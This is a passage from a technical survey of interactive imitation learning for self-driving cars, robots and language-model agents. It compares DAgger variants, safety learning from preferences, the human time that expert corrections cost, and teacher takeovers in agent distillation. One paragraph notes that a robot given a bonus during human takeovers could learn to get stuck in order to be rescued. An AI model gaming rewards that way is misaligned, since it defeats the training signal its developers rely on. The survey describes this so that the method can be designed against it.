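| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
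| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy lasted almost 100,000 steps. Brown and colleagues suspected that the learned rewards gave a small reward for every step survived, which would explain why the idle policy had a higher average estimate than the other policy. The cautious estimate correctly ranked it lower. In Breakout, however, the cautious estimate wrongly ranked the idle policy above one that played very well. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained little evidence about whether playing far better was good or bad. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of each policy and ranked both against the demonstrations. These two recordings corrected the error, raising the cautious estimate to 289.1 for the good policy and lowering it to −13.5 for the idle one.

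The estimate assumes that the expert's rankings follow the standard choice model and that her reward is a weighted sum of features the system has already learned. If those features leave out something she fears, the cautious estimate won't account for it. Calculating the estimate also normally requires running the policy, which for a car would have to happen in a simulator.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

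*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) trains a learner on recorded trajectories instead of having it question an expert. The learner gets a small set of "non-preferred" trajectories, which do the task well but clearly break the safety rules. Cities already have recordings of this kind, such as those of drivers who ran red lights and got to work on time. The learner also gets a large set of successful trajectories that range from safe to dangerous, with no labels showing which are safe.

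The learner first trains a cost model to give five-step stretches of driving from the non-preferred set a higher total cost than those from the mixed set. Some comparisons are wrong because the mixed set also contains dangerous driving, but it is safer on average than the non-preferred set. The learner then clones the mixed set, with a penalty for actions that the cost model predicts will lead to danger.

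Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three in which a robot had to navigate around hazards, with 50 non-preferred trajectories for each. OSIL improved on the best competing method's safety by a factor of nearly 2.8. On the speed-limit tasks, it did about as well as a version given the true costs. On one of the navigation tasks, its safety gradually worsened as the number of non-preferred trajectories fell from 50 to 5, and it still outperformed the competing methods when a fifth of those trajectories were mislabeled.

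The experts behind the mixed set have to be good at the task but needn't always be safe. The non-preferred set has to cover every kind of danger, because a car trained only on red-light violations learns nothing about passing too close to cyclists. It also has to leave out trajectories that are merely unsuccessful. When these were included, neither OSIL nor the methods it was compared with learned to be safe. Burnwal and colleagues picked the bad examples in their experiments using the true costs, which a city sorting through its traffic recordings wouldn't have.

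### What a crowd agrees on

People who want different things from a drive may still agree on what is dangerous. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to infer what they agree on from comparisons that people made for other purposes. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step.

If the penalty K for being unsafe is large enough, everybody prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. On a 100-step drive with personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the worst safe drive scores −100 and the best unsafe one scores 100 − K, so K must exceed 200. Lin and Brown proved that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from such people also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

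But the model learns the crowd's goals as well. If most of the comparisons come from people who like to drive slowly, it rewards slow driving, even on a new task that requires speed. Lin and Brown therefore group the comparisons by the goals that seem to underlie them and learn a way of behaving, or *skill*, for each group. A second policy then solves the new task by switching between skills, so the learned reward isn't added to the new task's reward. Since every skill stays within the shared limits, the combination should too.

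On six simulated control tasks, two versions of the skill method had 2% and 3% as many safety violations as agents that pursued only the task reward. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method that knew the true safety penalty. Adding the learned reward with equal weight led to 5% as many violations and earned 82% of the reward. When one goal supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, the skill method's average results changed by less than 2 percentage points, while those from adding the learned reward got worse by at least 10 points.

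Programs supplied all the comparisons, and some of the trajectories came from agents that had already behaved unsafely in the simulator. When Lin and Brown flipped some of these comparisons at random, safety declined but task reward hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the task reward would miss the problem. Real drivers may also not share the limits the method relies on. If one driver would speed to catch a train and another never would, they would disagree about the comparisons that should teach the car not to speed.

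## What does a question cost a human expert, and how good is the answer?

Li and Zhang's cost ratio C assigns the same cost to every state the expert labels. That works for a simulated expert, which answers immediately and with complete information about what the car was doing. But how long a human driver takes to answer, and how good her answer is, depend on how the system queries her.

### Labelling a drive after the fact

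When DAgger's β is zero, the learned policy drives the car, and the human expert only says how she would have steered. This is harder than driving because she can't turn the wheel a little, see how the car responds and adjust. She has to give the right angle, such as "11 degrees left", without that feedback.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested two ways of training a robot in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Starting from these, the student trained the robot in both ways, in an order that varied between students. In the first, the student gave 40 more demonstrations. In the second, the robot made 40 attempts, in two rounds of 20, and the student labeled its states with a mouse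 while watching the video at half speed.

The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%. So in this study, labels helped less than the same number of extra demonstrations, and labeling at half speed took at least twice as long as the robot's runs.

One reason was that the labels were poor. Five of the students steered the arm through five demonstrations each and then tried to enter the same commands through the labelling screen, but they could not reproduce their own actions accurately. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

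The other reason was that the robot's early mistakes took it to places that needed harder manoeuvres, such as backing up and approaching again. The networks trained on labels had a larger error on held-out data (3.4 mm against 2.1 mm in extension). DAgger is designed to visit such states, but learning to recover from early mistakes is of little use to a robot that will stop making them.

Simulations by Laskey and colleagues suggest that human error was a large part of the problem. With a flawless simulated expert in 100 random grid worlds, labels on the learner's states beat demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear rule, and the two did equally well when it was a deep decision tree. Labels from people can also work, as they did in the kart-racing experiment by Ross and colleagues, but that took 15 rounds. A study with ten students, one task and two rounds is too small to rule the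 method out.

The finding complicates the case for CRSAIL, which has the expert label states after the run. Labeling afterward avoids interrupting the expert but may lead to worse answers.

### Letting the driver take the wheel

Sharing control at random causes a different problem. If β is 0.5, the car follows the driver's steering at about half of the steps. Kelly and colleagues argue that she will feel this as lag and turn harder to compensate. Pilots who overcorrect in a similar way can make an aircraft oscillate. Her labels then reflect how she steers with partial control of the car, which can differ from how she would steer with full control.

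HG-DAgger avoids this by giving her full control from the moment she takes the wheel until she hands it back. In a simulation where a car had to weave between parked vehicles, each method started with 10,000 labelled states and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned fastest. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when β had fallen and the human had less control, which fits the explanation about lag but doesn't prove it. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. These counts are too small to support firm conclusions.

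The takeovers also helped determine how much disagreement among the learner's networks is too much, which EnsembleDAgger had left open. Kelly and colleagues recorded the disagreement at each takeover and set the limit at the average of the last quarter of the values, since those came from the best-trained policies. The finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above this limit as when it started from states below it.

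### What it costs to interrupt someone

If the car decides when to call, the driver can do something else in between, but every call interrupts her. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, a forerunner of ThriftyDAgger, measure the burden on her as

L × (number of switches) + (number of actions she takes),

where L is the time one switch takes, counted in actions. Each takeover involves two switches, one at the start and one at the end.

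Suppose an action lasts one second and a switch takes 15 seconds, because she has to put down her work and find out what is going on. If the car requests ten single actions at ten different moments, she makes 20 switches and spends 20 × 15 + 10 = 310 seconds. One continuous correction of ten actions needs only two switches and takes 2 × 15 + 10 = 40 seconds. With a fixed cost C per state, the total would be 10C in both cases.

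SafeDAgger tends to switch control back and forth between the robot and the human, because one classifier decides both when to call her and when to release her, and its output can hover around the threshold. LazyDAgger calls her in the same way, but while she acts, it compares her action with the one the robot would have taken. It returns control to the robot only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold, which reduces the switching. During training, LazyDAgger also adds noise to her actions so that each takeover covers more states.

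Hoque and colleagues tried both rules on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it. They trained the policy on 20 demonstrations and did not update it afterwards, so the trials measure how much the help improved performance during the task. The last column assumes that a switch takes as long as ten actions.

| Rule for calling the human | Successes in 10 trials | Switches | Human actions | Burden if L = 10 |
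|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 564 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 253 |

SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot before the human had got the cloth past the difficult stage, and the robot then used up its 15 permitted actions. LazyDAgger asked the human for more actions in total, so it demands less of the expert only if L exceeds 0.28. In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger cut the number of switches during training by 46% to 79%, and the break-even values of L were 0, 4.3 and 7.6. So SafeDAgger can demand less when switching takes almost no effort, for example when the expert is a program.

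A robot handling cloth can wait for help because the cloth lies still. But a car at 50 km/h travels more than 200 metres in 15 seconds, so it would have to call for help well before it reached the danger, or stop first.

### What it means when she doesn't step in

HG-DAgger learns nothing from the steps at which the driver left the wheel alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use these steps as evidence too. In their model, the probability that she intervenes, given the action she has in mind, is

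Φ(value of her action − value she expects from the robot's action − c),

where c is the effort of intervening and Φ turns the result into a probability (Φ(0) is 50%). What she expects matters because she has to decide before the robot acts.

Suppose c is 2. If her way of passing a cyclist is worth 4 points more than what she expects from the car, she takes over with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If she would only drive a little further left in the lane, which is worth half a point more, the probability is 7%. So when she doesn't take over beside the cyclist, she probably expected the car to pass well. If taking over is awkward and c is 5, she would take over for the same 4 points only 16% of the time, so her inaction is much weaker evidence of that.

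The robot is not given the expert's values or expectations. It trains one network to act as she would and another to predict what she expects of the robot, adjusting both until together they explain when she intervened and what she did. On a real arm, a starting policy trained on 120 demonstrations could not put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the comparison methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted their interventions better than an ordinary classifier did. The simulated comparisons are weaker evidence because the simulated human followed the same model that the learner assumed.

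People also react late. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes *Expert Intervention Learning* as treating states without an intervention as good enough, and states from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the driver hands back control as bad. If the driver takes one second to react and the system makes ten decisions a second, the ten steps before the takeover were already bad. A learner that treated every state without an intervention as good enough would mislabel those ten steps.

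*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when people step in. Eight people supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. They usually took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, and seldom in response to a single bad action. In held-out data, a rule based on recent progress predicted 61% of the interventions, against 45% for a rule based on how bad the current action was. Neither rule was precise, and fewer than one in five of the interventions that the progress rule predicted took place. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model uses only the current state, which they list as a limitation.

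The difference affects how far one can trust results from simulated experts. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they did with four real people, then repeated the test with simulated people. The ranking was identical when the simulated people reacted to stalled progress, but it shifted in favour of HG-DAgger when they reacted to single bad actions.

### How good the corrections are

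HG-DAgger treats the human's actions during a takeover as correct. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by estimating how many steps the task would still take after the human's action and dividing by the number after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. At that average, if the best action would leave 20 steps to go, a correction would leave about 63. Roughly 30% of the takeovers moved the robot further from its goal. Depending on the person, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases.

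A trained policy supplied the standard for "best", and the participants steered through a simplified control that could not rotate the gripper, so some of the shortfall came from the equipment rather than their judgement. But real corrections also come through imperfect equipment. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), people operating a robot remotely managed a precise insertion only about 40% of the time at the default setting. Making the robot move less for each hand movement raised the success rate and reduced the number of attempts. An operator can discard a failed demonstration and start again, but the exact situation in which a robot went wrong is hard to recreate, so a correction should succeed at the first attempt.

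Showing the person what the robot has learned so far also helps. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports an experiment in which people who saw this on a display predicted the robot's intention more accurately. They also taught better, and the robot made smaller errors.

Teegavarapu and colleagues respond to poor corrections by relying on them less. Their robot learns mainly from a reward for completing the task. A small bonus for what happens during a takeover encourages it to try similar actions without requiring it to copy them. If the bonus raised the value of the steps before the takeover, the robot would learn to get stuck in order to be rescued, so the method keeps two estimates of value and adds the bonus to only one. The method also requires a signal for success, which is easy to provide for putting a bottle in a bag and much harder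 for driving considerately.

### Human hours and success rates

Recent robot studies measure ordinary demonstrations in hours. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) trained a robot to fold clothes. The robot succeeded 34% of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% after 120. Another 40 hours brought no improvement (82%). The study attributes the remaining failures to states that only the robot gets into, and concludes that fixing them requires human interventions. These failures are another example of covariate shift, and the plateau suggests that asking the expert becomes attractive once more demonstrations stop helping.

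The number of demonstrations a person can record in an hour also depends on the method. In *FOMI* (2026), recording demonstrations without a robot took less than half as long as recording them by controlling the robot remotely. The times below are calculated from the average speed of collection.

| Demonstrations per task | Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 with the robot | 30 minutes | 70.5% |
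| 25 without it | 14 minutes | 42.0% |
| 50 without it | 28 minutes | 59.1% |
| 100 without it | 56 minutes | 78.4% |

With about half an hour of work for each method, the slower one produced the better robot. Its advantage would have looked larger if the methods had been compared on equal numbers of demonstrations, and a comparison of collection speed alone would have missed it.

The clearest recent figures on corrections come from two tasks in which Teegavarapu and colleagues improved a two-armed robot. They started from a large pretrained model adjusted with 25 demonstrations per task. Both methods they compared combined rewards and corrections, but only theirs gave a bonus. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of 10 trials with the bonus and 30% without it. During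 training on the backpack task, the human stepped in 17 times with the bonus and 36 times without it.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much human time a correction takes. The human was in control for 18.1% of the training steps on the backpack task and 10.7% on the pouring task. If someone has to watch throughout, each corrected step takes about 5.5 steps of human time on the backpack task and 9.3 on the pouring task, compared with one for a demonstration. C is therefore between about 5 and 10, not counting the time to reset the scene. C also rises during training, because a better robot needs fewer corrections while the human watches just as long. The estimate is too high to the extent that the robot also learns from its own steps.

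### Experts who are inconsistent, tired or at odds

Human experts are inconsistent partly because they act on memory as well as the current state, according to *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022). The harm from this inconsistency depends on the kind of error.

Random slips mostly cost extra data. When Laskey and colleagues replaced the simulated expert's label with a random one 30% of the time, the learner still reached the expert's level, only later. (The theory is less kind to demonstrations with noisy actions, which can hide where the ideal drive leads.)

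Conflicting labels can do more harm than noisy ones, even when each label is a good answer. If two drivers pass the traffic island on different sides, at −5 and 5 degrees, the steering angle with the lowest squared loss is the average, 0 degrees, which takes the car straight into the island. More labels from the same two drivers only make the learner's estimate converge more tightly on 0 degrees. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw a milder conflict when a person corrected the robot towards one way of grasping an object while the robot was converging on another that worked equally well.

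Errors that are always in the same direction don't average out. If a tired driver brakes half a second late and the car makes ten decisions a second, her labels are five steps behind, and the car learns to brake late. Firouzkouhi and colleagues list operator fatigue as one of the burdens of labelling, but a count of queries doesn't include it. Sessions in the study by Laskey and colleagues lasted two hours on average. Varying the order of the two methods kept fatigue from counting against only one of them, but it doesn't show how much the labels deteriorated.

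When several experts answer, the system can take a vote, average the answers, or leave some out. A vote would get the car past the traffic island, but it would discard one good way round. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) describes MEGA-DAgger, a method that filters out unsafe demonstrations and rates each expert separately for different scenarios.

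### When the expert is a slow solver

Gawas and colleagues study experts that are optimisation programs. In their test case, patients ring a clinic one after another for an appointment. For each caller, the receptionist must choose a physician or refuse the request, and the urgent patients tend to ring last. A solver can find a good decision but may need seconds or minutes for each one, while a learned policy that imitates it needs milliseconds.

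A solver doesn't get bored and has no other work to interrupt, so a question takes only computing time. The user can also choose how good the answer must be, because the solver computes a bound on the best possible solution as it searches and can stop once its own solution is within a chosen percentage of that bound. With a tolerance of 2%, the learned policies were about as good as those trained on nearly optimal answers, with roughly half the computation. The same amount of computation would therefore produce about twice as many labels. A human expert's accuracy can't be set this way, and hurrying her may introduce errors of unknown size.

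Solvers can also be inconsistent, for example when they base each answer on a random sample of possible futures. Repeating the question works with a solver, unlike with a driver. The system can query the solver on the same state several times with different samples and take the majority answer.

Policies did better when they imitated a solver that weighed many possible futures before deciding than when they imitated one that knew in advance who would ring. The all-knowing solver makes the best decisions in hindsight, but the learner can't see the reasons for them. For example, it may refuse a caller at nine because it knows that an urgent patient will ring just before noon. DAgger's extra rounds of questions helped mainly with this solver. With the other experts, a single batch of labelled states was enough for the policy to generalise well. This is only one scheduling problem, but there,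 choosing a solver that faced the same uncertainty as the learner helped more than continuing to question the all-knowing one.

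## Do expert queries pay when training language-model agents?

Like a solver, a large language model is an expert that needs only computing time to answer. Developers often train a small model (the *student*) to imitate a stronger one (the *teacher*) because the student is cheaper to run.

The student here is an *agent*, meaning that it uses tools to work on a task over many turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning and usually a command, such as a web search or an instruction to a terminal. The environment runs the command and returns the output. Each turn counts as one action. The state consists of the task, the student's earlier turns and everything the tools have returned. The horizon ranges from 5 turns for a search question to 100 for a software repair. Realizability usually fails, as it typically does in distillation.

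Covariate shift affects these agents too. Because the state includes the student's own words, a wrong guess stays in the history even after the student has undone its effects. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift on ten software problems, using students trained by cloning Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They turned the histories into vectors and measured the distance between the students' and the teacher's at each turn. The distance rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30, then more slowly.

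Training a language-model agent is easier than training the car in one respect, because a program can often check the result, for example by running a project's tests on the code the agent repaired. The developer then knows the reward at the end of a run, and wants the teacher to show how to do the task rather than to judge which results are good.

### Whose states, and whose actions?

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main training methods by who produces the states and who produces the actions that the student trains on.

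| Method | States from | Actions from | How much each action counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Teacher | All equally |
| Reinforcement learning from checkable outcomes | Student | Student | By the result of the run |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | By the teacher's probabilities |
| DAgger | Both, mixed | Teacher | All equally |

*Supervised fine-tuning* on the teacher's runs is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss.

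In *reinforcement learning from checkable outcomes*, the student learns from its own runs and a score at the end of each. A common version, GRPO, has the student attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the student learns nothing from the task, as He, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PivotOPD*.

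*On-policy distillation* also starts with the student's own runs, but the teacher reads them and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that the student wrote. *TurnOPD* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary distillation, in which the teacher only supplies demonstrations. The weight of a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the weight is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. This form of imitation queries the teacher at every token. Each query takes little compute because the teacher only scores the student's text and doesn't generate its own. But the method needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide.

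Distillation can only adjust what the student already does. He et al. trained an 8-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an egg. The teacher was a copy of the student with extra information. The failure rate on new tasks fell from 79% to 56%. But failures that followed a *pivotal mistake*, an action that takes the agent further from its goal or makes the task impossible, only fell from 51% to 49% of tasks. The student had almost stopped making the original mistakes, but it still gave the right action less than a 1% probability at each of those turns. It would probably never try that action in a group of eight attempts, so training had almost no correct actions to reinforce.

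### Letting the teacher finish the run

If the teacher writes the action itself, the student can learn something it would never have tried. Lauffer and colleagues collect such actions through *on-policy expert corrections*:

1. The student starts work on a software problem.
2. At a random turn, no later than about the thirtieth, the teacher takes over and works to the end. It receives the history in its own format, with no hint that another model wrote it.
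3. The system keeps the run only if the repaired code passes all the tests.
4. The student trains on the teacher's turns. Its own turns stay in the history, but it doesn't learn to repeat them.

In one run, the student searched 29 turns for a bug without finding it. The teacher then found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of them at the start. Training on 3,000 more full demonstrations raised this to 36.0%. A mixture of 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations raised it to 39.0%, and a mixture with 2,000 demonstrations raised it to 40.0%. Corrections also helped a 7-billion-parameter student more than demonstrations did.

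These gains depended on leaving some data out of training. When the 32-billion-parameter student also trained on its own turns, it scored 31.8%, hardly better than before. Some runs passed the tests even though the agent had repeated one action three times in a row or read files twenty times in a row. Such runs made up only 3.6% of the data, but leaving them in lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

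Lauffer and colleagues compared methods by the number of training runs, a count that excludes the teacher's work on runs they discarded. On 2,476 harder problems, only 12% of the runs succeeded, so each usable example took about eight attempts.

### Asking at every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger, with the teacher labelling every turn. The probability β that the teacher acts in a turn starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 per round until it reaches 0.6. They ran five rounds of 512 tasks each, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher.

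The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified that students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved after each kind of training.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

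DAgger beat distillation, the strongest existing method in the comparison, by 3.9 points for one student model and 3.6 for the other. Those margins equal 18 and 17 of the 466 tasks that Li and colleagues could run. Chance could explain part of a difference that size, but the six rows of results rank in the same order for both students.

The other methods did not all train on the same data. Reinforcement learning used 293 tasks, and the rest used 2,338. Supervised fine-tuning used only the 684 runs that passed the tests, while DAgger could use up to 2,560 because it accepted any run that ended with a valid submission. In a fairer test, the methods trained on equal amounts of data, and the smaller student was scored on 100 of the tasks. DAgger reached 26%, while supervised fine-tuning never exceeded 20%.

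Because β never falls below 0.6, the chance that the student takes any particular five turns in a row is at most 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The training runs therefore contain few of the long stretches of error that occur when a student works alone. Letting the student take up to 40 turns before the teacher finishes covers those stretches better, but it helped less. This is probably because a weak student soon stops making progress, so the teacher often takes over from a hopeless position. Li and colleagues give the same reason for the slow start of distillation.

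The teacher must write an answer at every turn, for up to 100 turns per run. Li and colleagues mention this expense as a limitation, but they compare the methods by amount of training data, not teacher cost.

### Counting everything the teacher writes

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) makes the teacher's cost the basis of comparison. The experiments start with a student that has already learned from demonstrations, and test whether further spending on the teacher should buy more demonstrations or takeovers. The bill for a teacher that a company rents out by the token is

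p_in × (N_in − N_cache) + p_cache × N_cache + p_out × N_out.

N_in is the number of the teacher's input tokens, N_cache is how many of those the provider still has stored from the previous call, and N_out is the number of the teacher's output tokens. Each p is a price per token. Compared with new input, output usually costs four to five times as much and stored input about a tenth as much. The sum covers every call, including those whose output the developer later discards. Where the researchers ran the teacher on their own machines, they counted its output tokens instead.

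In all three recipes, the student first completes a run, and the teacher takes over from a random turn of it.

- **OP-Short** stops the teacher after a few turns and keeps everything it wrote.
- **OP-Success** lets the teacher finish and keeps only the successful runs, much as Lauffer and colleagues do.
- **OP-Critical** calls the teacher only for runs in which the student failed, and again keeps only the successes.

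The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the student on the takeovers and demonstrations together. They tested it on HotpotQA, where the agent must combine several Wikipedia passages to answer a question, on ALFWorld, and on OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, a set of 70 command-line tasks. The table compares the student trained with unfiltered takeovers to the best student trained on demonstrations alone. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

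| Benchmark | Length of takeover | Gain in points | Teacher cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 turns | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev | 3 turns | 5.4 (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | To the end | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

The saving of 83% is large partly because extra demonstrations helped little on that benchmark. Increasing their number from 1,520 to 15,209 raised the score only from 11.4% to 13.2%, with a peak of 13.6% in between. Adding 760 short takeovers raised it to 19.1%. Even reinforcement learning on top of all the demonstrations reached only 16.7%. With 70 tasks, the size of the gain is still very uncertain. The HotpotQA gain is small but well established, since the test has 7,405 questions. On ALFWorld, the takeovers may not have improved the score.

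Takeovers worked better when combined with demonstrations than on their own. On OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, a student trained only on three-turn takeovers scored 14.7%, while one trained on the same number of examples, half of them demonstrations, scored 19.1%. Lauffer and colleagues also got their best results from a mixture.

### Which answers are worth buying?

In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, discarding the teacher's failures did not clearly improve accuracy. It reduced the training data but not the cost of the teacher, because the developer had already paid for the discarded text. OP-Critical decides whether to call the teacher before paying for the call. This cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld compared with letting the teacher finish every run. Accuracy was about the same when the length of each takeover was suitably limited.

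Filtering can also do serious harm. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a student trained on all of the teacher's completed takeovers scored 30.75% on multi-turn tasks. Keeping only the takeovers with a correct outcome lowered the score to 16.50%. Only 37.2% of the takeovers passed this filter, and those removed came mostly from the situations that were hardest to recover from, where the student most needed examples.

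In *When and What to Teach*, whenever the student web agent failed a task, the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, tried it from the beginning. In one experiment, 41 of 87 such calls, nearly half, produced no usable example. The paper's rule for skipping failures that the teacher probably can't solve, together with a second rule that trims the training data, reduced calls by 22.6% on average. But in three of the four comparisons the student also completed fewer tasks, for example 46 instead of 50 out of 150. Skipping tasks that the teacher will probably fail has the same drawback as filtering out its failed attempts.

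Other methods choose when the teacher steps in during a run. *DTDD* (2026) lets the teacher take over when it and the student diverge, much like SafeDAgger in driving. On ALFWorld, the takeover rate was 90% at first and almost zero by the end, apart from a brief rise when training became unstable. The best average success rate rose from 76.5% to 81.3%.

In He and colleagues' method, the teacher reads a finished run and its result, then points out a few turns where the student may have gone wrong and names the right action there and for the next few turns. The student writes the reasoning itself, so the teacher's answers are short. On failed ALFWorld runs, at least one of the turns the teacher picked was within one turn of a true pivotal mistake 78% of the time, at least twice as often as with random picks. On SWE-bench Verified, the method improved a student's score by 3.2 points, compared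 with 0.2 for ordinary distillation.

### Why a few turns can be better value than one

When the teacher takes over a run, much of the cost comes from reading the history. Suppose new input costs $1 per million tokens, stored input $0.10 and output $5. The student's history has 20,000 tokens, and each further turn adds 500 tokens from the teacher and 500 from the tools. The teacher's first turn costs 2.25 cents, including 2 cents for reading the history. The next two cost about 0.55 cents each, because the provider has already stored most of the history. Three turns in a row therefore cost about 3.4 cents, compared with 6.75 cents for single turns in three different runs.

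A turn at the same depth in a full demonstration would also cost about 0.55 cents. In this example, the cost ratio C is about 4 for single answers and about 2 for three-turn takeovers.

A single turn may also be too short to show a recovery. He and colleagues replayed 72 failed ALFWorld runs that contained a pivotal mistake. Without help, 8% of the replays succeeded, compared with 59% when the researchers replaced the mistake with the right action. Leaving the mistake in and supplying the right action on each of the next two turns worked almost as well, with 58% succeeding. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) likewise found that teachers could complete tasks from positions their students had reached, for every pair of models it tested.

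In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, lengthening the teacher's takeovers from one turn to three on OpenThoughts-TB-Dev added 11% to the total teacher cost and 7.8 points to the score. On HotpotQA, going from one turn to two added 29% to the cost and only 0.4 points to the score. On ALFWorld, five turns scored 2.8 points more than one, though that difference could be due to chance.

Letting the teacher continue to the end of a run usually adds less than its first few turns. The longer the teacher works, the further the run moves from anything the student would reach by itself. On OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, three-turn takeovers cost 22% less than full ones and scored nearly as high. The last turns can even hurt. When the researchers cut OP-Critical's takeovers on HotpotQA after the third turn, they removed only 1.6% of the training text, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points. They suspect that the longest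 takeovers happen when the teacher itself is struggling. No theory yet predicts the best takeover length, so it has to be found by trial and error.

### Is the money better spent on reinforcement learning or distillation?

On HotpotQA, OP-Short with single-turn takeovers scored 50.4% on a set of development questions after about 22 minutes on a machine with eight GPUs. Two versions of reinforcement learning that started from the same student needed 4.5 and 5.6 times as much compute to pass that score. The teacher's 3,000 answers cost $0.67, which the researchers counted as 2 of the 22 minutes. Retraining the student took 15 minutes, so the number of queries to the teacher hardly matters when it is this cheap.

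Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, an advantage that this comparison leaves out. The students in the studies by Lauffer and colleagues, by Li and colleagues and in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and stronger models were available to teach them, but the developer of the strongest model has no better teacher to use.

The comparison with distillation used ALFWorld and a student with 0.6 billion parameters. OP-Short raised its success rate in unfamiliar households from 71.5% to 77.2%, using 0.67 processor-hours. Distillation never got above 72.9%, even after 9.9 processor-hours. Part of the time difference arises because processors sit idle during distillation, waiting for new runs. OP-Short used as many arithmetic operations as about six of distillation's twelve passes through the tasks. The researchers trained each method only once,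 so the exact scores may not repeat.

Distillation is also getting faster. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) reports that most of its time goes to generating the student's runs. Its method ends a run once the teacher assigns too low a probability to the student's text, and starts new runs from saved openings of runs that were going well. On a customer-service benchmark, it matched the performance of ordinary distillation 3.7 times as fast. A similar speed-up on ALFWorld would close much of the gap in processor time, but would not explain why distillation stopped improving.

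### When the expert is a person

None of these language-model experiments used a human teacher, and Lauffer and colleagues mention one only as a possible extension. The results apply only partly to human teachers, particularly if the developer wants to learn what a person prefers.

Suppose we train an agent to maintain software the way the owner would. A stronger model can show the agent how to fix a bug, but the owner may prefer to keep the bug because the fix would change a function her customers rely on. If the agent imitates the stronger model, it learns that model's guess about what the owner wants. The fixed code passes every test, so neither the filters nor a reward based on the tests would reveal the mistake.

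OP-Success and OP-Critical both need a program that can tell success from failure. If success means that the owner is satisfied, each check requires asking her another question. OP-Short needs no check, so it would be the easiest of the three to use with a human expert. On-policy distillation can't be used with one, because people can't state a probability for every token.

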